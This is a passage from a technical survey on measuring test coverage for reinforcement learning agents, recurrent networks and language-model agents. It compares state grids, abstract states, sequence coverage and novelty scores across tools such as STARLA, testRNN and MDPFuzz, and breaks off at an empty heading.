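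Suppose a car's state consists of its speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead. In training, the speed ranged from 0 to 30 metres per second and the gap from 0 to 100 metres. Dividing each range into five equal intervals gives 25 cells. A test in which the car slows down behind a queue passes through speeds of 25, 20, 10 and 4 with gaps of 70, 50, 30 and 10, so it visits four cells, or 16%. If the variables are counted separately, the test covers four of the five intervals for each, or 80%. It doesn't reach the minimum or maximum of either range. If the agent can brake, hold its speed or accelerate, there are 75 state-action pairs, and the test covers four of them, or 5%.

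The single count includes both the highest speeds and the shortest gaps, but the test never combined them. A tester would probably want to see the cell for that combination first.

### How the number of cells grows

A grid over two variables is small, but the number of cells multiplies with each added variable. BipedalWalker, a common benchmark in which a simulated two-legged robot crosses rough ground, has a state of 24 numbers: four for the movement of the body, eight for the joints, two for whether each foot touches the ground, and ten distance readings of the terrain ahead. Dividing the range of each number into ten intervals gives $10^{24}$ cells. A test set of 5,000 episodes with 300 steps each visits 1.5 million states, so it covers at most 1.5 in every $10^{18}$ cells.

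More computing time does not help. Kang, You and colleagues (2026) ran about 445,000 random episodes of BipedalWalker in 12 hours for *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a benchmark of five fuzzing methods and random testing. If every episode had lasted the full 300 steps and no two states had shared a cell, they would have covered about 1.3 in $10^{16}$ of the grid's cells. At that rate, covering the whole grid would take about ten trillion years. A grid this fine also cannot guide a search, for the same reason that the finest grids for recurrent networks cannot.

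Counting smaller groups of variables brings the totals down.

| Variables counted together | Items in total | Items that one state covers | States needed for 100%, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 24 | 10 |
| 2 | 27,600 | 276 | 100 |
| 3 | 2,024,000 | 2,024 | 1,000 |
| 24 | $10^{24}$ | 1 | $10^{24}$ |

The last column indicates how little the lower rows of a coverage report can require. Ten states would give 100% single coverage if every variable were in its lowest interval in the first state, its next interval in the second, and so on. State boundary coverage would in theory need only two states, one with every variable at its minimum and one with every variable at its maximum.

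Pairwise coverage is stricter, but it misses any failure that depends on three conditions at once. Take a car for which the gap is either long or short, the speed either low or high, and the next lane either free or occupied. Four states cover all 12 pairwise items:

| Gap | Speed | Next lane |
|---|---|---|
| long | low | free |
| long | high | occupied |
| short | low | occupied |
| short | high | free |

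No tested state combines a short gap, high speed and an occupied lane, where the car can neither stop in time nor swerve. A tester who relies on pairwise coverage assumes that combinations of two variables are enough to trigger most faults. Three-way coverage would catch this case, but it requires about 73 times as many items for BipedalWalker and would still miss failures that need four conditions.

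All these counts also ignore order. An episode and the same states shuffled at random get identical scores.

### Why full state-action coverage would be a bad sign

Adding actions makes the total even larger. BipedalWalker's policy sets four motors at each step, so with ten intervals per motor, the grid of states and actions has $10^{28}$ cells. The main difficulty, though, is that a deterministic policy chooses only one action in each exact state. If a cell is small enough for the policy to act the same way throughout, tests can cover only one of its actions. With three possible actions, coverage then stops at 33%, however long testing continues.

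State-action coverage can go higher where a cell contains states that the policy treats differently. In the earlier example, gaps of 21 and 39 metres lie in the same interval, but a car may brake at the first and hold its speed at the second. To reach 100%, the agent would have to take every action in every cell, including accelerating towards a stationary queue ten metres away. Either such an agent would be dangerous, or the grid would be too coarse to separate states where an action is safe from states where it is not. State-action coverage is therefore more useful as a record than as a target. If the agent braked in 40 test states of one cell and accelerated in two, those two are worth examining.

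### Coverage in a fuzzer for agents

Wan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-guided fuzzing for deep reinforcement learning systems*, observe that training often favours some environment settings over others, so an agent can fail in particular cases even when its average performance is high. Their tool, DRLFuzz, searches for such cases. According to Guo and colleagues, it prioritises seeds that have led to new coverage and whose earlier episodes earned little reward, and it is applied to small video games such as Flappy Bird, Catcher and Pong.

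DRLFuzz uses Q-values to decide how to change its inputs, rather than changing them at random. A Q-value is the network's estimate of the total future reward for taking a given action in a given state. After one step, the tester can compare this estimate with the reward just received plus the highest Q-value in the next state. If the original estimate was 8, the reward was 1 and the highest next Q-value is 5, the updated estimate is 6 (ignoring any discount for later rewards), and the discrepancy is 2. DRLFuzz alters a state in the direction that increases this discrepancy. A large discrepancy suggests that the network's estimates are inconsistent around that state, perhaps because its training included few similar states.

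The tool keeps a new input if its coverage record differs enough from those of the existing seeds. This rule needs a distance between records but no total to divide by, which makes it closer to the novelty score of MDPFuzz than to the percentages of Shi, Yin and Zheng. It avoids the problem of $10^{24}$ cells, but a tester cannot use it to measure how much remains unexplored.

### Projecting states onto a map

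Kusari (2020), in *Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reduces every state to two numbers before counting. His measure, Approximate Pseudo-Coverage, uses t-SNE, a method that draws a map of high-dimensional points on which similar points stay close together. The procedure runs during training:

1. Run k episodes and store every state.
2. Make a two-dimensional t-SNE map of the stored states.
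3. Lay a grid over the map, with limits set by the outermost points and a cell size chosen by the user.
4. Mark each cell that contains at least one point.
5. Empty the store, repeat with the next k episodes, and add the newly marked cells to the earlier ones.

Coverage is the number of marked cells divided by the number of cells in the grid. Kusari calls it "pseudo" because a higher value is better but there is no exact upper limit. For instance, a roughly round map leaves the corners of a square grid empty, so its coverage could not get much above 79%.

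Because the data determine the grid's limits, reaching a new state can lower the coverage score. Suppose 60 of 100 cells are filled, and then one unusual state extends the grid by two columns of ten cells. Coverage falls from 60% to 51% (61 of 120 cells).

Step 5 is a more serious weakness. A t-SNE map has no fixed axes, so the same states can land in different places on two maps. If the agent repeated its first batch of episodes, those states could fall in new cells on the second map, and coverage would rise. The principal component analysis that Du and colleagues use for recurrent networks does not have this problem, because the tester computes the axes once and projects every later state onto them. The t-SNE grid would be sound if the tester mapped the states from all the test sets under comparison together, but the tester would then have to redraw the map for every new test.

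Kusari also uses coverage to choose where training episodes start. At first, the program chooses nearly every start by exploring unfamiliar regions. It picks a random point, finds the nearest starting state it already knows, and steps from there towards the point. As training continues, it more often makes small changes to the start that has earned the highest reward. In 50 runs of each method on Cartpole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, coverage after 1,000 episodes was 19.5% higher than with ordinary starts, and reward per episode was 42.3% higher. Both were also higher in a simulated highway task.

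These results concern how well an agent learns. They don't show whether a test set with higher pseudo-coverage would find more faults in a finished agent. A tester would also have to reverse the second half of the strategy, because variations on the most successful start are unlikely to reveal many failures.

A simpler projection keeps only a few variables that a person can interpret. *Learning Task-Agnostic Action Spaces for Movement Optimization* (2020) plots the forward speed, rotation and height of simulated bodies to compare two ways of exploring. Like t-SNE, this projection loses information, because it omits the other variables, but a tester knows what each axis shows.

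### Grouping states by the agent's own estimates

A map or a grid groups states that look alike to the tester. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, group states that look alike to the agent. In their tool, STARLA, two states $s_1$ and $s_2$ belong to the same abstract state if, for every action $a$,

$$\left\lceil \frac{Q(s_1,a)}{d} \right\rceil = \left\lceil \frac{Q(s_2,a)}{d} \right\rceil,$$

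where the brackets mean rounding up and $d$ is the width of a bucket. With two actions and $d = 1$, a state with Q-values 10.2 and 9.6 falls into buckets 11 and 10, and so does a state with 10.9 and 9.9. A third state with 11.1 and 9.9 falls into buckets 12 and 10 and counts as different. With $d = 5$, all three are together.

The number of state variables no longer matters, since a camera image with a million pixels and a state of four numbers both reduce to one bucket per action. Buckets also guarantee that if state A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. This would not hold if states matched whenever their Q-values differed by less than 0.5, because 1.0 would match 1.4 and 1.4 would match 1.8, but 1.0 would not match 1.8.

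Zolfagharian and colleagues state that the agent chooses the same action in every state within an abstract state. That is true when the states' Q-values are identical, but not always when they only fall in the same buckets. For $d = 1$, a state whose two actions have Q-values of 10.2 and 10.4 falls in the same buckets as a state where they have Q-values of 10.4 and 10.2, but the agent prefers a different action in each.

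A deeper problem with using these groups as coverage items is that they depend on the agent's judgement, which is what the tests are meant to check. Suppose a driving agent fails to notice a white lorry against a bright sky and gives the blocked road the same Q-values as an open one. Both situations then fall into one abstract state, so a single test on an open road covers that state without revealing the fault. Full coverage would mean that the tests had produced every listed combination of Q-value estimates, whatever the actual situations were.

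STARLA uses the abstract states to search for episodes that contain a functional fault, meaning that the agent reaches an unsafe state, whatever its reward. It does not itself report coverage. The search is a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters good episodes to produce better ones.

1. Run the agent from random starts to get an initial population.
2. Train a random forest (a classifier made of many decision trees) to predict whether an episode is faulty from the abstract states that occur in it. Episodes from the agent's training add further examples.
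3. Score each candidate by its total reward, the predicted probability of a fault, and the agent's certainty, which is the average gap between the probabilities of its chosen action and the next most likely one. The search favours low reward, high fault probability and low certainty.
4. Combine episodes. The program cuts one episode at a random point, finds another that passes through the same abstract state, and joins the beginning of one to the end of the other.
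5. Occasionally alter one state slightly, for example the pole's angle, and run the agent from there.
6. Keep the best candidates for each score and repeat, for up to ten generations.
7. Run the final candidates and discard those that the agent does not reproduce.

Combining episodes takes no simulation time, because the program runs the joined episodes only at the end. If the agent then chooses a different action from the one in the episode, STARLA shows it the recorded state in place of the real one, and continues if the agent now takes the expected action. The researchers defend this swap as similar to sensor noise. They report that the cosine distance between the two states was below 0.25 in 94% of cases for Cart-Pole and 99% for Mountain Car, where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill.

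Cosine distance compares only the directions of two vectors, so very different states can have a small distance between them. Mountain Car's state consists of a position between −1.2 and 0.6 and a velocity between −0.07 and 0.07. If the researchers used the raw values, the distance between position −0.5 with velocity 0.05 and position −1.0 with velocity −0.05 is only 0.01, even though the car is in a different place and moving in the opposite direction. Some of the failures may therefore show that the agent reacts badly to false observations, rather than that it chooses badly in states it observes correctly.

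Zolfagharian and colleagues compared STARLA with random testing on two agents, giving both methods the same number of executed episodes. In one comparison they assumed the initial population was already available and left it out of the episode budget, and in the other they included it. The figures for STARLA are averages over 20 runs.

| Agent | Initial population | Episodes executed | Faulty episodes, STARLA | Faulty episodes, random | Increase |
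|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | free | 5,441 | 2,367 | 1,789 | 32% |
| Cart-Pole | counted | 6,941 | 2,861 | 2,291 | 25% |
| Mountain Car | free | 2,948 | 466 | 390 | 19% |
| Mountain Car | counted | 4,448 | 657 | 591 | 11% |

All four differences are statistically significant, but the agents failed easily. Random testing made the Cart-Pole agent fail in a third of its episodes and the Mountain Car agent in 13%, whereas Kang and colleagues deliberately chose agents that fail in only 1.1% to 7.2% of random episodes. At a 1.1% failure rate, the 1,500 random episodes that STARLA used for Cart-Pole would contain about 17 failures, which is very few for a classifier to learn from. STARLA's classifier had 733 faulty examples for Cart-Pole, including those from training. As in the DeepStellar comparison, the totals count failures, not distinct faults.

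The experiment supports using abstract states to find failures, though the gain on weak agents was modest. It does not test whether visiting more abstract states reveals more faults, because STARLA searches for combinations of abstract states that resemble known failures and does not reward new combinations.

### Choosing the states that matter

Another way to shorten the list is to leave out states in which almost any action would do. In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, Tappler, Cano Córdoba and colleagues (2022) find critical states using a search that solves the task without the agent. The search tries actions one after another, and when it reaches a dead end, it backtracks to an earlier state and tries a different action. The points where it had to backtrack are the boundary states.

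The researchers use the video game Super Mario Bros. as an example. Suppose the search makes the character run right until he falls into a pit. The search goes back to the edge and tries a jump, but the jump comes too late. It then goes back another step, and from there the character jumps and lands safely. The state just before that successful jump is critical because one choice there leads to a loss and another avoids it. The researchers then place the agent near the boundary states and check whether it escapes.

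A few dozen such states can replace a grid with more cells than anyone could visit, and each comes with evidence that a way out exists. Full coverage would mean that the agent had faced every critical choice the search encountered, but those choices lie along the route the search happened to take. A longer route over a platform might contain other pits, and an agent that took it would meet dangers missing from the list. The method also requires a simulator that can return to an earlier state and a task that a search can solve.

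### What belongs in the denominator

Coverage can reach 100% only if tests can cover every item in the total. In BipedalWalker, the two foot contacts are either 0 or 1, so eight of the ten intervals for each contact always stay empty. This alone limits single coverage to 224 out of 240, or 93%, and pairwise coverage to 87%. It also leaves only 4% of the cells in the full grid possible. Many of those cells are impossible too, because neighbouring beams among the ten distance readings hit the same stretch of ground and cannot vary independently. A tester can give the contacts two intervals each, but there is no comparable fix for combinations of joint angles that the robot's body does not allow.

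Other states are physically possible but unreachable under the policy. A robot that walks well never lies on its back, so the cells for that position stay empty however good the tests are. With a worse policy, the robot would fall and fill some of them. The same tests can therefore give higher coverage for a worse agent, and a rise in coverage after retraining may mean that the agent has got worse. To find out exactly which cells a policy can reach, a tester would have to work out all of its possible behaviour, which testing is meant to avoid.

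Coverage also depends on the choice of starting states. In *Learning Task-Agnostic Action Spaces for Movement Optimization*, random exploration that always began from the standard upright, motionless pose covered the state space poorly and spent much of the simulation time in fallen positions. The paper's own exploration method reached more varied states in the same number of samples. An empty cell may therefore reflect how the tester starts the episodes more than how the agent behaves.

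Ranges taken from training can be too narrow or too wide. If a driving agent never exceeded 90 kilometres per hour in training, the grid ends at 90, and tests can cover all of it without showing how the agent drives at 110. Only boundary coverage counts tests that go to the edge. Ranges can also be too wide because an agent behaves almost at random early in training, and one violent spin can stretch a range far beyond what the trained policy will produce. If normal values run from 0 to 3 and a single accident reached 30, ten equal intervals put all normal behaviour into the first. A tester can trim such extremes, but may also remove the states that an agent reaches shortly before a crash.

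Du and colleagues avoid counting impossible cells in recurrent networks by including only cells that the training data visited. The same rule would work for environment states, but the total would then exclude every region that training missed. Tests would reach full coverage by revisiting all the regions the agent met in training, which are the regions where a well-trained agent is least likely to fail.

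*Improving the Exploration of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Domains using Planning* (2020) instead ties the total to the amount of data. For $N$ recorded states in $D$ dimensions, it cuts each dimension into

$$\left\lceil \left(\frac{N}{5}\right)^{1/D} \right\rceil$$

intervals, so that evenly spread data would put about five states in each cell. When rounding up produces more cells than states, it rescales the result, which amounts to dividing the number of occupied cells by $N$. For 1.5 million states in 24 dimensions, the formula gives two intervals per dimension and about 16.8 million cells, and the rescaled total is 1.5 million. A score of 100% is then possible, but it means only that no two recorded states shared a cell. Because the grid changes with $N$, a larger test set can also score lower than a smaller one that it contains.

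A tester can compare two test sets run on the same policy and the same fixed grid by counting the cells each set visited. The comparison needs no percentage and holds however many of the other cells are impossible to reach. The tester can also inspect each cell that only one of the sets reached.

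## Coverage of ordered sequences

State coverage ignores order, and transition coverage preserves only the order of neighbouring states. Sequence coverage preserves more because it measures coverage of runs of several consecutive transitions. It comes from the testing of finite-state machines, which have a fixed list of states and, for each state and input, one output and one next state.

### Sequences of n transitions

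Let $Q_n$ be the set of all sequences of $n$ consecutive transitions that a model allows, and $Q_n^T$ the set of those that occur anywhere in the tests. Then

$$\mathrm{SeqCov}_n = \frac{|Q_n^T|}{|Q_n|}.$$

With $n = 1$ this is ordinary transition coverage, and the criteria in *DeepCruiser* do not extend to longer sequences. In *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, Chow (1978) calls a sequence of $n$ transitions an $(n-1)$-switch, so a single transition is a 0-switch and a pair is a 1-switch. This generalises the pairs that Pimont and Rault proposed in 1976. *Overview of Test Coverage Criteria for Test Case Generation* (2022) still uses this numbering, giving "0-switch coverage" as another name for the coverage of all transitions.

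Suppose a robot with memory moves between neighbouring cells in a three-cell corridor, 1-2-3. It fails only when it returns to cell 3 right after leaving it (3-2-3), perhaps because it remembers the door there as still closing. A tester sends it along the route 1-2-3-2-1. The robot visits all three cells and makes all four possible moves without failing, so state and transition coverage are both 100%.

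There are six possible sequences of two moves. The test contains three of them (1-2-3, 2-3-2 and 3-2-1), so coverage is 50%. The failing sequence is among the three it misses (1-2-1, 2-1-2 and 3-2-3). The longer route 1-2-1-2-3-2-3-2-1 contains all six and triggers the failure.

| Moves in the sequence | Possible sequences | Covered by 1-2-3-2-1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 (100%) |
| 2 | 6 | 3 (50%) |
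| 3 | 8 | 2 (25%) |
| 4 | 12 | 1 (8%) |

The totals grow slowly here because a robot at either end of the corridor can move only one way. If every state has b successors, each extra transition multiplies the total by b. On the DeepSpeech grid with three axes and ten intervals, Du and colleagues found about 530 abstract states with about 20 transitions each. That gives roughly 11,000 single transitions, and would give about 210,000 sequences of two transitions and 4.3 million of three. Many of these sequences may be impossible, since a grid model also allows sequences that no input produces.

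Chow tests longer sequences because some errors show up late. He separates operation errors, where the machine gives the wrong output, from transfer errors, where the output is right but the machine moves to the wrong state. Tests that take every transition reveal all operation errors. A transfer error stays invisible until a later input gets the wrong response, so a test that stops right after the faulty transition misses it.

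Covering every pair of transitions reveals more transfer errors, but not all. Two tests may reach the same transition by different routes, and a correct machine might end each route in a different state and happen to give the expected output both times. Chow therefore defines a stricter criterion, under which the tests must reach all continuations of a transition by the same route. He proves that with n-switches this criterion finds every operation error, transfer error and surplus state, provided that for any two states of the machine some sequence of n inputs produces different outputs. It doesn't find missing states.

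For practical use he preferred another method, which follows each transition with inputs chosen to identify the resulting state. He tried it with pencil and paper on published designs. In a graphics command language with seven states, about 400 short sequences exposed eight errors, but transition coverage alone would also have exposed all eight. In a process-control module with five states, 48 sequences exposed a subtle error that a test set covering all transitions, or even all pairs, could have missed. Two small designs are limited evidence, but they show that whether longer sequences expose additional errors can depend on the system.

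### When order matters

Take a policy that has no memory, observes the whole environment state and always makes the same choice in the same state. Suppose also that the oracle judges single actions. The policy's action in state $s$ is $\pi(s)$ however it got there, and the verdict depends only on $s$ and $\pi(s)$. One visit to $s$ settles the matter, so tests that visited every concrete state once would find every failure, in whatever order they did so. (A policy that chooses partly at random would need repeated visits, but still in no particular order.)

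The corridor robot does not meet the first condition, because its action in cell 2 depends on where it came from. Similarly, the toy network's response to the input 0.8 depended on whether it had received that input before.

Partial observation can make order matter even for a policy without memory. Suppose a car's camera shows a parked van. In one run a child walked behind the van two seconds earlier, and in another there is no child. The image is the same in both runs and the car keeps its speed, which is safe only when there is no child. A tester who counts images will consider the situation covered after the safe run. If the simulator records the child's position and the tester counts full states, the tester can distinguish the two runs without considering order.

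The tester's abstraction can hide a difference in the same way. In the earlier driving example, gaps of 21 and 39 metres fell into one interval, though a car might brake at the first and hold its speed at the second. A car enters this interval near 39 metres if its gap was previously longer, and near 21 if it was shorter. The previous cell therefore preserves some of the detail the grid removed, and two transitions into the same cell can distinguish situations that the cell alone merges.

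Finally, the requirement may concern the whole run. Suppose a traffic-light controller must never keep a side street waiting for more than two minutes. The controller can usually give the main road another ten seconds of green, but not if it has already done so twelve times in a row.

In all four cases, a richer state would make the sequences unnecessary. If the corridor robot's state includes the previous cell as well as the present one, there are four states with six transitions between them, and these transitions are exactly the six two-move sequences. The traffic-light controller needs only a timer in its state. Sequence coverage is useful mainly when the tester does not know what is missing from the state or cannot record it. It is an imperfect substitute for a richer state because it captures only as much history as fits into n transitions. With one decision every ten seconds, capturing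 the traffic-light failure requires sequences of 13 decisions. Even two choices per decision give 8,192 possible sequences, while a timer would need only a handful of values.

### How testRNN turns a trace into a string

testRNN, a tool for LSTM networks, keeps the number of sequences manageable by compressing each trace heavily before counting. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Coverage Guided Testing for Recurrent Neural Networks*, call the measure temporal coverage. It works as follows:

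1. At each step, add up all the numbers in the hidden state and take the absolute value. The trace becomes a single curve.
2. Choose a range of steps, cut it into w segments of equal length and average the curve within each.
3. Standardise the averages with the mean and standard deviation from the training data, so that 0 is typical and 1 is one standard deviation above it.
4. Divide the scale into a few ranges, each with its own letter, and replace each average with the letter of its range.

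Each run then produces one string of w letters. If Γ is the set of letters, there are $|\Gamma|^w$ possible strings, and temporal coverage is the share of them that at least one test has produced. The experiments use three letters and five segments, so there are $3^5 = 243$ possible strings.

Suppose a range of ten steps has the standardised values 0.2, 0.4, 1.5, 1.1, −0.1, 0.3, −1.2, −0.8, 0.9 and 0.7. Five segments of two steps have the averages 0.3, 1.3, 0.1, −1.0 and 0.8. Let a stand for values below −0.43, b for values from −0.43 to 0.43 and c for higher values. These cutoffs divide a normal distribution into three equally likely parts. The resulting string is bcbac, one of 243 possible strings, so this test covers 0.4% of them. No test can cover more than one string, so full coverage takes at least 243 tests.

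An earlier paper on the tool, *testRNN* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), shows why the compression is necessary. In that paper, the number of patterns grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the user has to pick a limited range, such as the last 50 of 500. With one letter per step and two possible letters, there are 64 patterns over six steps and about $10^{15}$ over 50.

The compression also discards a lot. In the example, a jump from 0 to 2.6 within the second segment would give the same average as the values 1.5 and 1.1. For film reviews, each letter represents an average over about 20 words. Step 1 takes the absolute value, so hidden states that sum to +0.5 and −0.5 count as equal, whereas the earlier version recorded positive and negative numbers separately. Each string describes one fixed stretch of the input, while an n-switch can occur anywhere in a run.

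testRNN starts with random changes to its seeds. When these no longer raise coverage much, it picks a missing string and measures how far each candidate is from it. To turn bcbac into bbbac, the second average has to fall from 1.3 to 0.43, so the distance is 0.87. The tool changes the closest candidates at random, keeps the best results and repeats until it reaches the string or runs out of attempts. Its two other measures concern single steps: boundary coverage looks for extreme values inside the network, and step-wise coverage for large changes from one step to the next.

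### What the testRNN experiments found

Huang and colleagues tested four networks, each with a different task: recognising handwritten digits, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, predicting how readily molecules dissolve in fat, and identifying human activities in videos. Neuron coverage differed little between varied and uniform tests. With seeds from a single class of digit, 5,000 tests reached 93% neuron coverage but only 38% temporal coverage. With seeds from all ten classes, the same number of tests reached 100% neuron coverage and 79% temporal coverage. The other networks showed the same pattern, so temporal coverage responds to variety in the inputs.

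Another comparison is less convincing. A minimal set of digit tests with 100% neuron coverage reached 10% temporal coverage, and a similar set for film reviews reached 2%. The researchers conclude that existing measures miss much of an LSTM's behaviour. However, any small set of tests will score low on temporal coverage, because a single test can activate many neurons but produces only one string.

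The evaluation of the search compared random changes with changes aimed at covering missing items. Each strategy began with 200 seeds, and the figures are averages over five repetitions.

| Network | Tests | Temporal coverage: random | Temporal coverage: targeted | Failures: random | Failures: targeted | Seeds with a failure: random | Seeds with a failure: targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
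| Digits | 10,000 | 66% | 79% | 226 | 244 | 18 | 32 |
| Film reviews | 10,000 | 77% | 82% | 308 | 367 | 88 | 97 |
| Molecules | 2,000 | 91% | 95% | 812 | 834 | 190 | 194 |
| Videos | 10,000 | 31% | 66% | 3,613 | 4,201 | 112 | 156 |

The targeted search found 3% to 19% more failures. The last two columns are closer to a count of distinct faults than the totals are. For digits, the number of seeds that led to a failure rose from 18 to 32, a much larger percentage increase than in total failures.

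These gains cannot be attributed to temporal coverage alone, because the search targeted all three of the tool's measures. For digits and videos, the failing inputs from the targeted search also differed more from their seeds, by 27% and 21% on average, which could explain some of the extra failures. For film reviews, the changes were smaller and the number of failures still rose by 19%, so this is the strongest of the four results.

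In a comparison on digits, testRNN and DeepStellar each generated 100,000 tests from 100 seeds. DeepStellar found 1,588 failures when guided by states and 1,661 when guided by transitions. testRNN found 1,778 with random changes and 1,830 with targeted ones, so raising temporal coverage from 70% to 100% added only 52 failures, or 3%. Most of testRNN's lead over DeepStellar therefore comes from something other than coverage guidance, perhaps from how the two tools alter images.

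Huang and colleagues also report that testRNN's tests covered 78% of DeepStellar's states and 64% of its transitions, whereas DeepStellar's tests reached at most 20% temporal coverage. But they had first reduced the test sets to minimal ones, and the 100 seeds alone had reached 24% temporal coverage. The reduction probably removed tests that added nothing to DeepStellar's own measures but would have added new strings.

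They also tried temporal coverage as a stopping rule, testing two networks for molecules until each reached 95% temporal coverage. The first reached it after 2,936 tests, of which 37.1% failed, and the second after 6,727 tests, of which 1.0% failed. The rule provides a common point for comparing networks, but which one is judged more robust depends entirely on the failures.

A smaller experiment used a digit network with a backdoor, which an attacker plants during training so that a small mark on an image triggers a chosen answer. For three classes of digit, marked images raised temporal coverage two or three percentage points above that of the training data, while ordinary test images did not raise it. On a network without the backdoor, marked images added no more coverage than ordinary ones. The effect is only about five to seven of the 243 strings, but the comparisons with ordinary images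 and a clean network make it easier to interpret than most results in the paper.

### Tool-call sequences of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses which tool to call at each step, such as a web search or a database. The model's input includes a record of earlier steps, so the agent has a memory and the order of its calls can affect what it does next. With ten tools there are 1,000 possible sequences of three calls and 100,000 of five, without counting the different arguments each call can take.

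*Evaluating LLMs on Sequential API Call Through Automated Test Generation* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2025; a different Huang) comes closest to the n-switch idea. Its tool, StateGen, writes programming tasks for language models. A state consists of the program's variables and any data held on remote servers, and a transition is a call that creates, changes or deletes some of these. StateGen counts pairs of calls, linking each call to the latest earlier call that affected the data it uses, so the two need not be adjacent. For example, if a program creates a voice, checks the account balance and then generates speech with that voice, StateGen pairs creating the voice with generating the speech.

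At each step, StateGen lists the calls possible in the current state and prioritizes those that would form a new pair. If there are none, it chooses at random, with lower odds for pairs that have occurred often. It can also add a branch to the program. Two language-model agents then turn the program into plain-language instructions, and running the program supplies the correct result for the oracle. Huang and colleagues used the method to build a benchmark of 120 manually checked tasks on web sessions, numerical arrays and speech generation, and report that the tasks are challenging for current models. However, coverage is measured only on the reference programs. The pairs in a model's own solution are not counted, and its calls may be quite different if it misinterprets the task.

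*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) measures coverage from traces of an agent's runs. Each step of a trace records the action, the tool if there was one, the output and the cost. Coverage has five parts: the tools used, the decision paths, the states, boundary cases and the variety of underlying models. A tester can calculate it from existing traces without paying for new runs. The evaluation comprises 7,605 trials with five models and three scenarios. Its main results concern how cheaply a tester can detect that an agent has got worse after a change, and they don't establish that covering more paths exposes more failures.

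Bhardwaj also stresses that the same prompt can lead to different runs, which complicates any count of sequences. If an agent makes a certain sequence of calls in one run out of 20, a tester needs 45 runs of the same prompt for a 90% chance of seeing it at least once. When a sequence is missing, the tester may therefore need to repeat the same prompt more times rather than write a new test.

There is no agreed coverage standard yet. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) finds that practitioners rely on project-specific judgements, such as a sample of trajectories or a tolerable failure rate, and proposes coverage of tool-use patterns, trajectories and memory states as a research direction. Even ordinary branch coverage is low for conditions that depend on history. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) examines the harness, the conventional code that carries out a model's decisions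 and returns the results to it. Existing tests exercised both outcomes for 43% of the branch conditions that depend on the content of a tool call, but for only 22% of those that depend on the state of the agent's context. The paper attributes such gaps partly to the difficulty of rebuilding a context that changes as the agent runs. A tester can fill in a tool call by hand because its format is fixed, but a context results from all the steps before it.

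## Novelty and diversity of whole trajectories

A tester can count sequences only after dividing the states into groups, and even then the possible sequences soon outnumber any set of tests. Many tools for agents therefore give each run a novelty score, which measures how much its trajectory differs from those of earlier runs. Pang and colleagues give three reasons for using such a score in MDPFuzz. The state space is too large to divide up easily. A run can have any length, but coverage criteria usually need a fixed number of items. The states in a run depend on one another, but neuron coverage treats its items separately.

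A novelty score suits the fuzzing loop, which only has to identify runs new enough to keep, but it doesn't measure how much is left to test. If tests have covered 40 of 100 cells, 60 remain, but a tester can't work out from a novelty score of 0.3 how many unfamiliar runs are still to be found. When runs stop scoring as new, the tests may have reached everything the agent does, or the changes to the inputs may be too small to reach the rest, so a tester can't use the score to determine when testing is complete. The score also depends on timing, because the same run is new early in a campaign and familiar later. Pang and colleagues had no percentage for comparing how much two versions of their tool explored, so they plotted the two fitted distributions and compared the areas by eye.

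### How MDPFuzz scores a run

The obvious way to score a run's novelty is to measure its distance to every stored run and take the smallest. Pang and colleagues timed this for a driving agent whose runs have 100 steps with 17 numbers each. Comparing a new run with 100 stored runs took 5.31 seconds, with 1,000 it took 54.19 seconds, and with 3,000 it took 156.87 seconds. Their own score took 0.25 seconds regardless of the number of previous runs. At 157 seconds per new run, a 12-hour campaign could fit about 275 tests, whereas MDPFuzz ran 3,587 on this agent.

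The gap is probably partly due to the code. The distance method needs about 0.05 seconds per stored run, which is slow for comparing two lists of 1,700 numbers. Even 0.25 seconds is short only compared with the running time of a slow simulator. In the replication study, Mazouni found that MDPFuzz spent more time computing the score than running the agent in every task except the driving simulator CARLA.

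The score is a probability density, which is high where earlier data lie close together and low where there are few or none. Estimating one density for all 1,700 numbers of a run would take far more runs than a campaign produces. Pang and colleagues avoid this with the Markov property, by which the next state depends only on the present one. For a run of $M$ states, the density then splits into one factor per step:

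$$p(s_0,\ldots,s_{M-1}) = p(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{M-2} p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t) = p(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{M-2}\frac{p(s_t,s_{t+1})}{p(s_t)}.$$

Each factor expresses how usual the next state is after the present one. The tool needs only two densities, one for single states (17 numbers) and one for pairs of successive states (34 numbers). It models each as a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of $K$ bell-shaped distributions:

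$$p(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \phi_k\,\mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, \Sigma_k).$$

Here $\phi_k$ is the weight of component $k$, $\mu_k$ its centre and $\Sigma_k$ its spread. Pang and colleagues use ten components.

Fitting a mixture normally means going through all the data again whenever a run is added. MDPFuzz instead updates three running averages for each component. When it adds a state $x$, it calculates a weight $w_k$ for how well component $k$ accounts for $x$, and then sets

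$$G_0^k \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,G_0^k + \gamma w_k, \quad G_1^k \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,G_1^k + \gamma w_k x, \quad G_2^k \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,G_2^k + \gamma w_k x x^{\top},$$

with $\gamma = 0.01$. The component's weight, centre and spread follow from these averages; the centre, for example, is $G_1^k / G_0^k$. Suppose one component accounts for all the data and is centred on a speed of 10 metres per second. A single state at 20 moves the centre to 10.1, and a run of 100 such states moves it to about 16.3.

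By then, everything the component learned before that run carries only 37% of the weight, and after five such runs less than 1%. The mixtures therefore describe recent additions better than old ones, and behaviour from early in the campaign can look new again. The printed algorithm also uses each component's raw density at $x$ as the weight, without the usual division by the sum over all components. If the algorithm is taken literally, a state far from every component would hardly change the mixture, and similar runs would keep counting as new. The pseudocode may simply omit the division.

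A passing run joins the pool if it earned less reward than the run it came from or if its density is below 0.01. In an example by Pang and colleagues, a new run has a density of 0.008, so the tool keeps it and updates the mixtures, which raises the run's density to 0.048. Later runs like it will have about the same density, so the tool will discard them unless they earn less reward than the runs they came from.

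### What the density depends on

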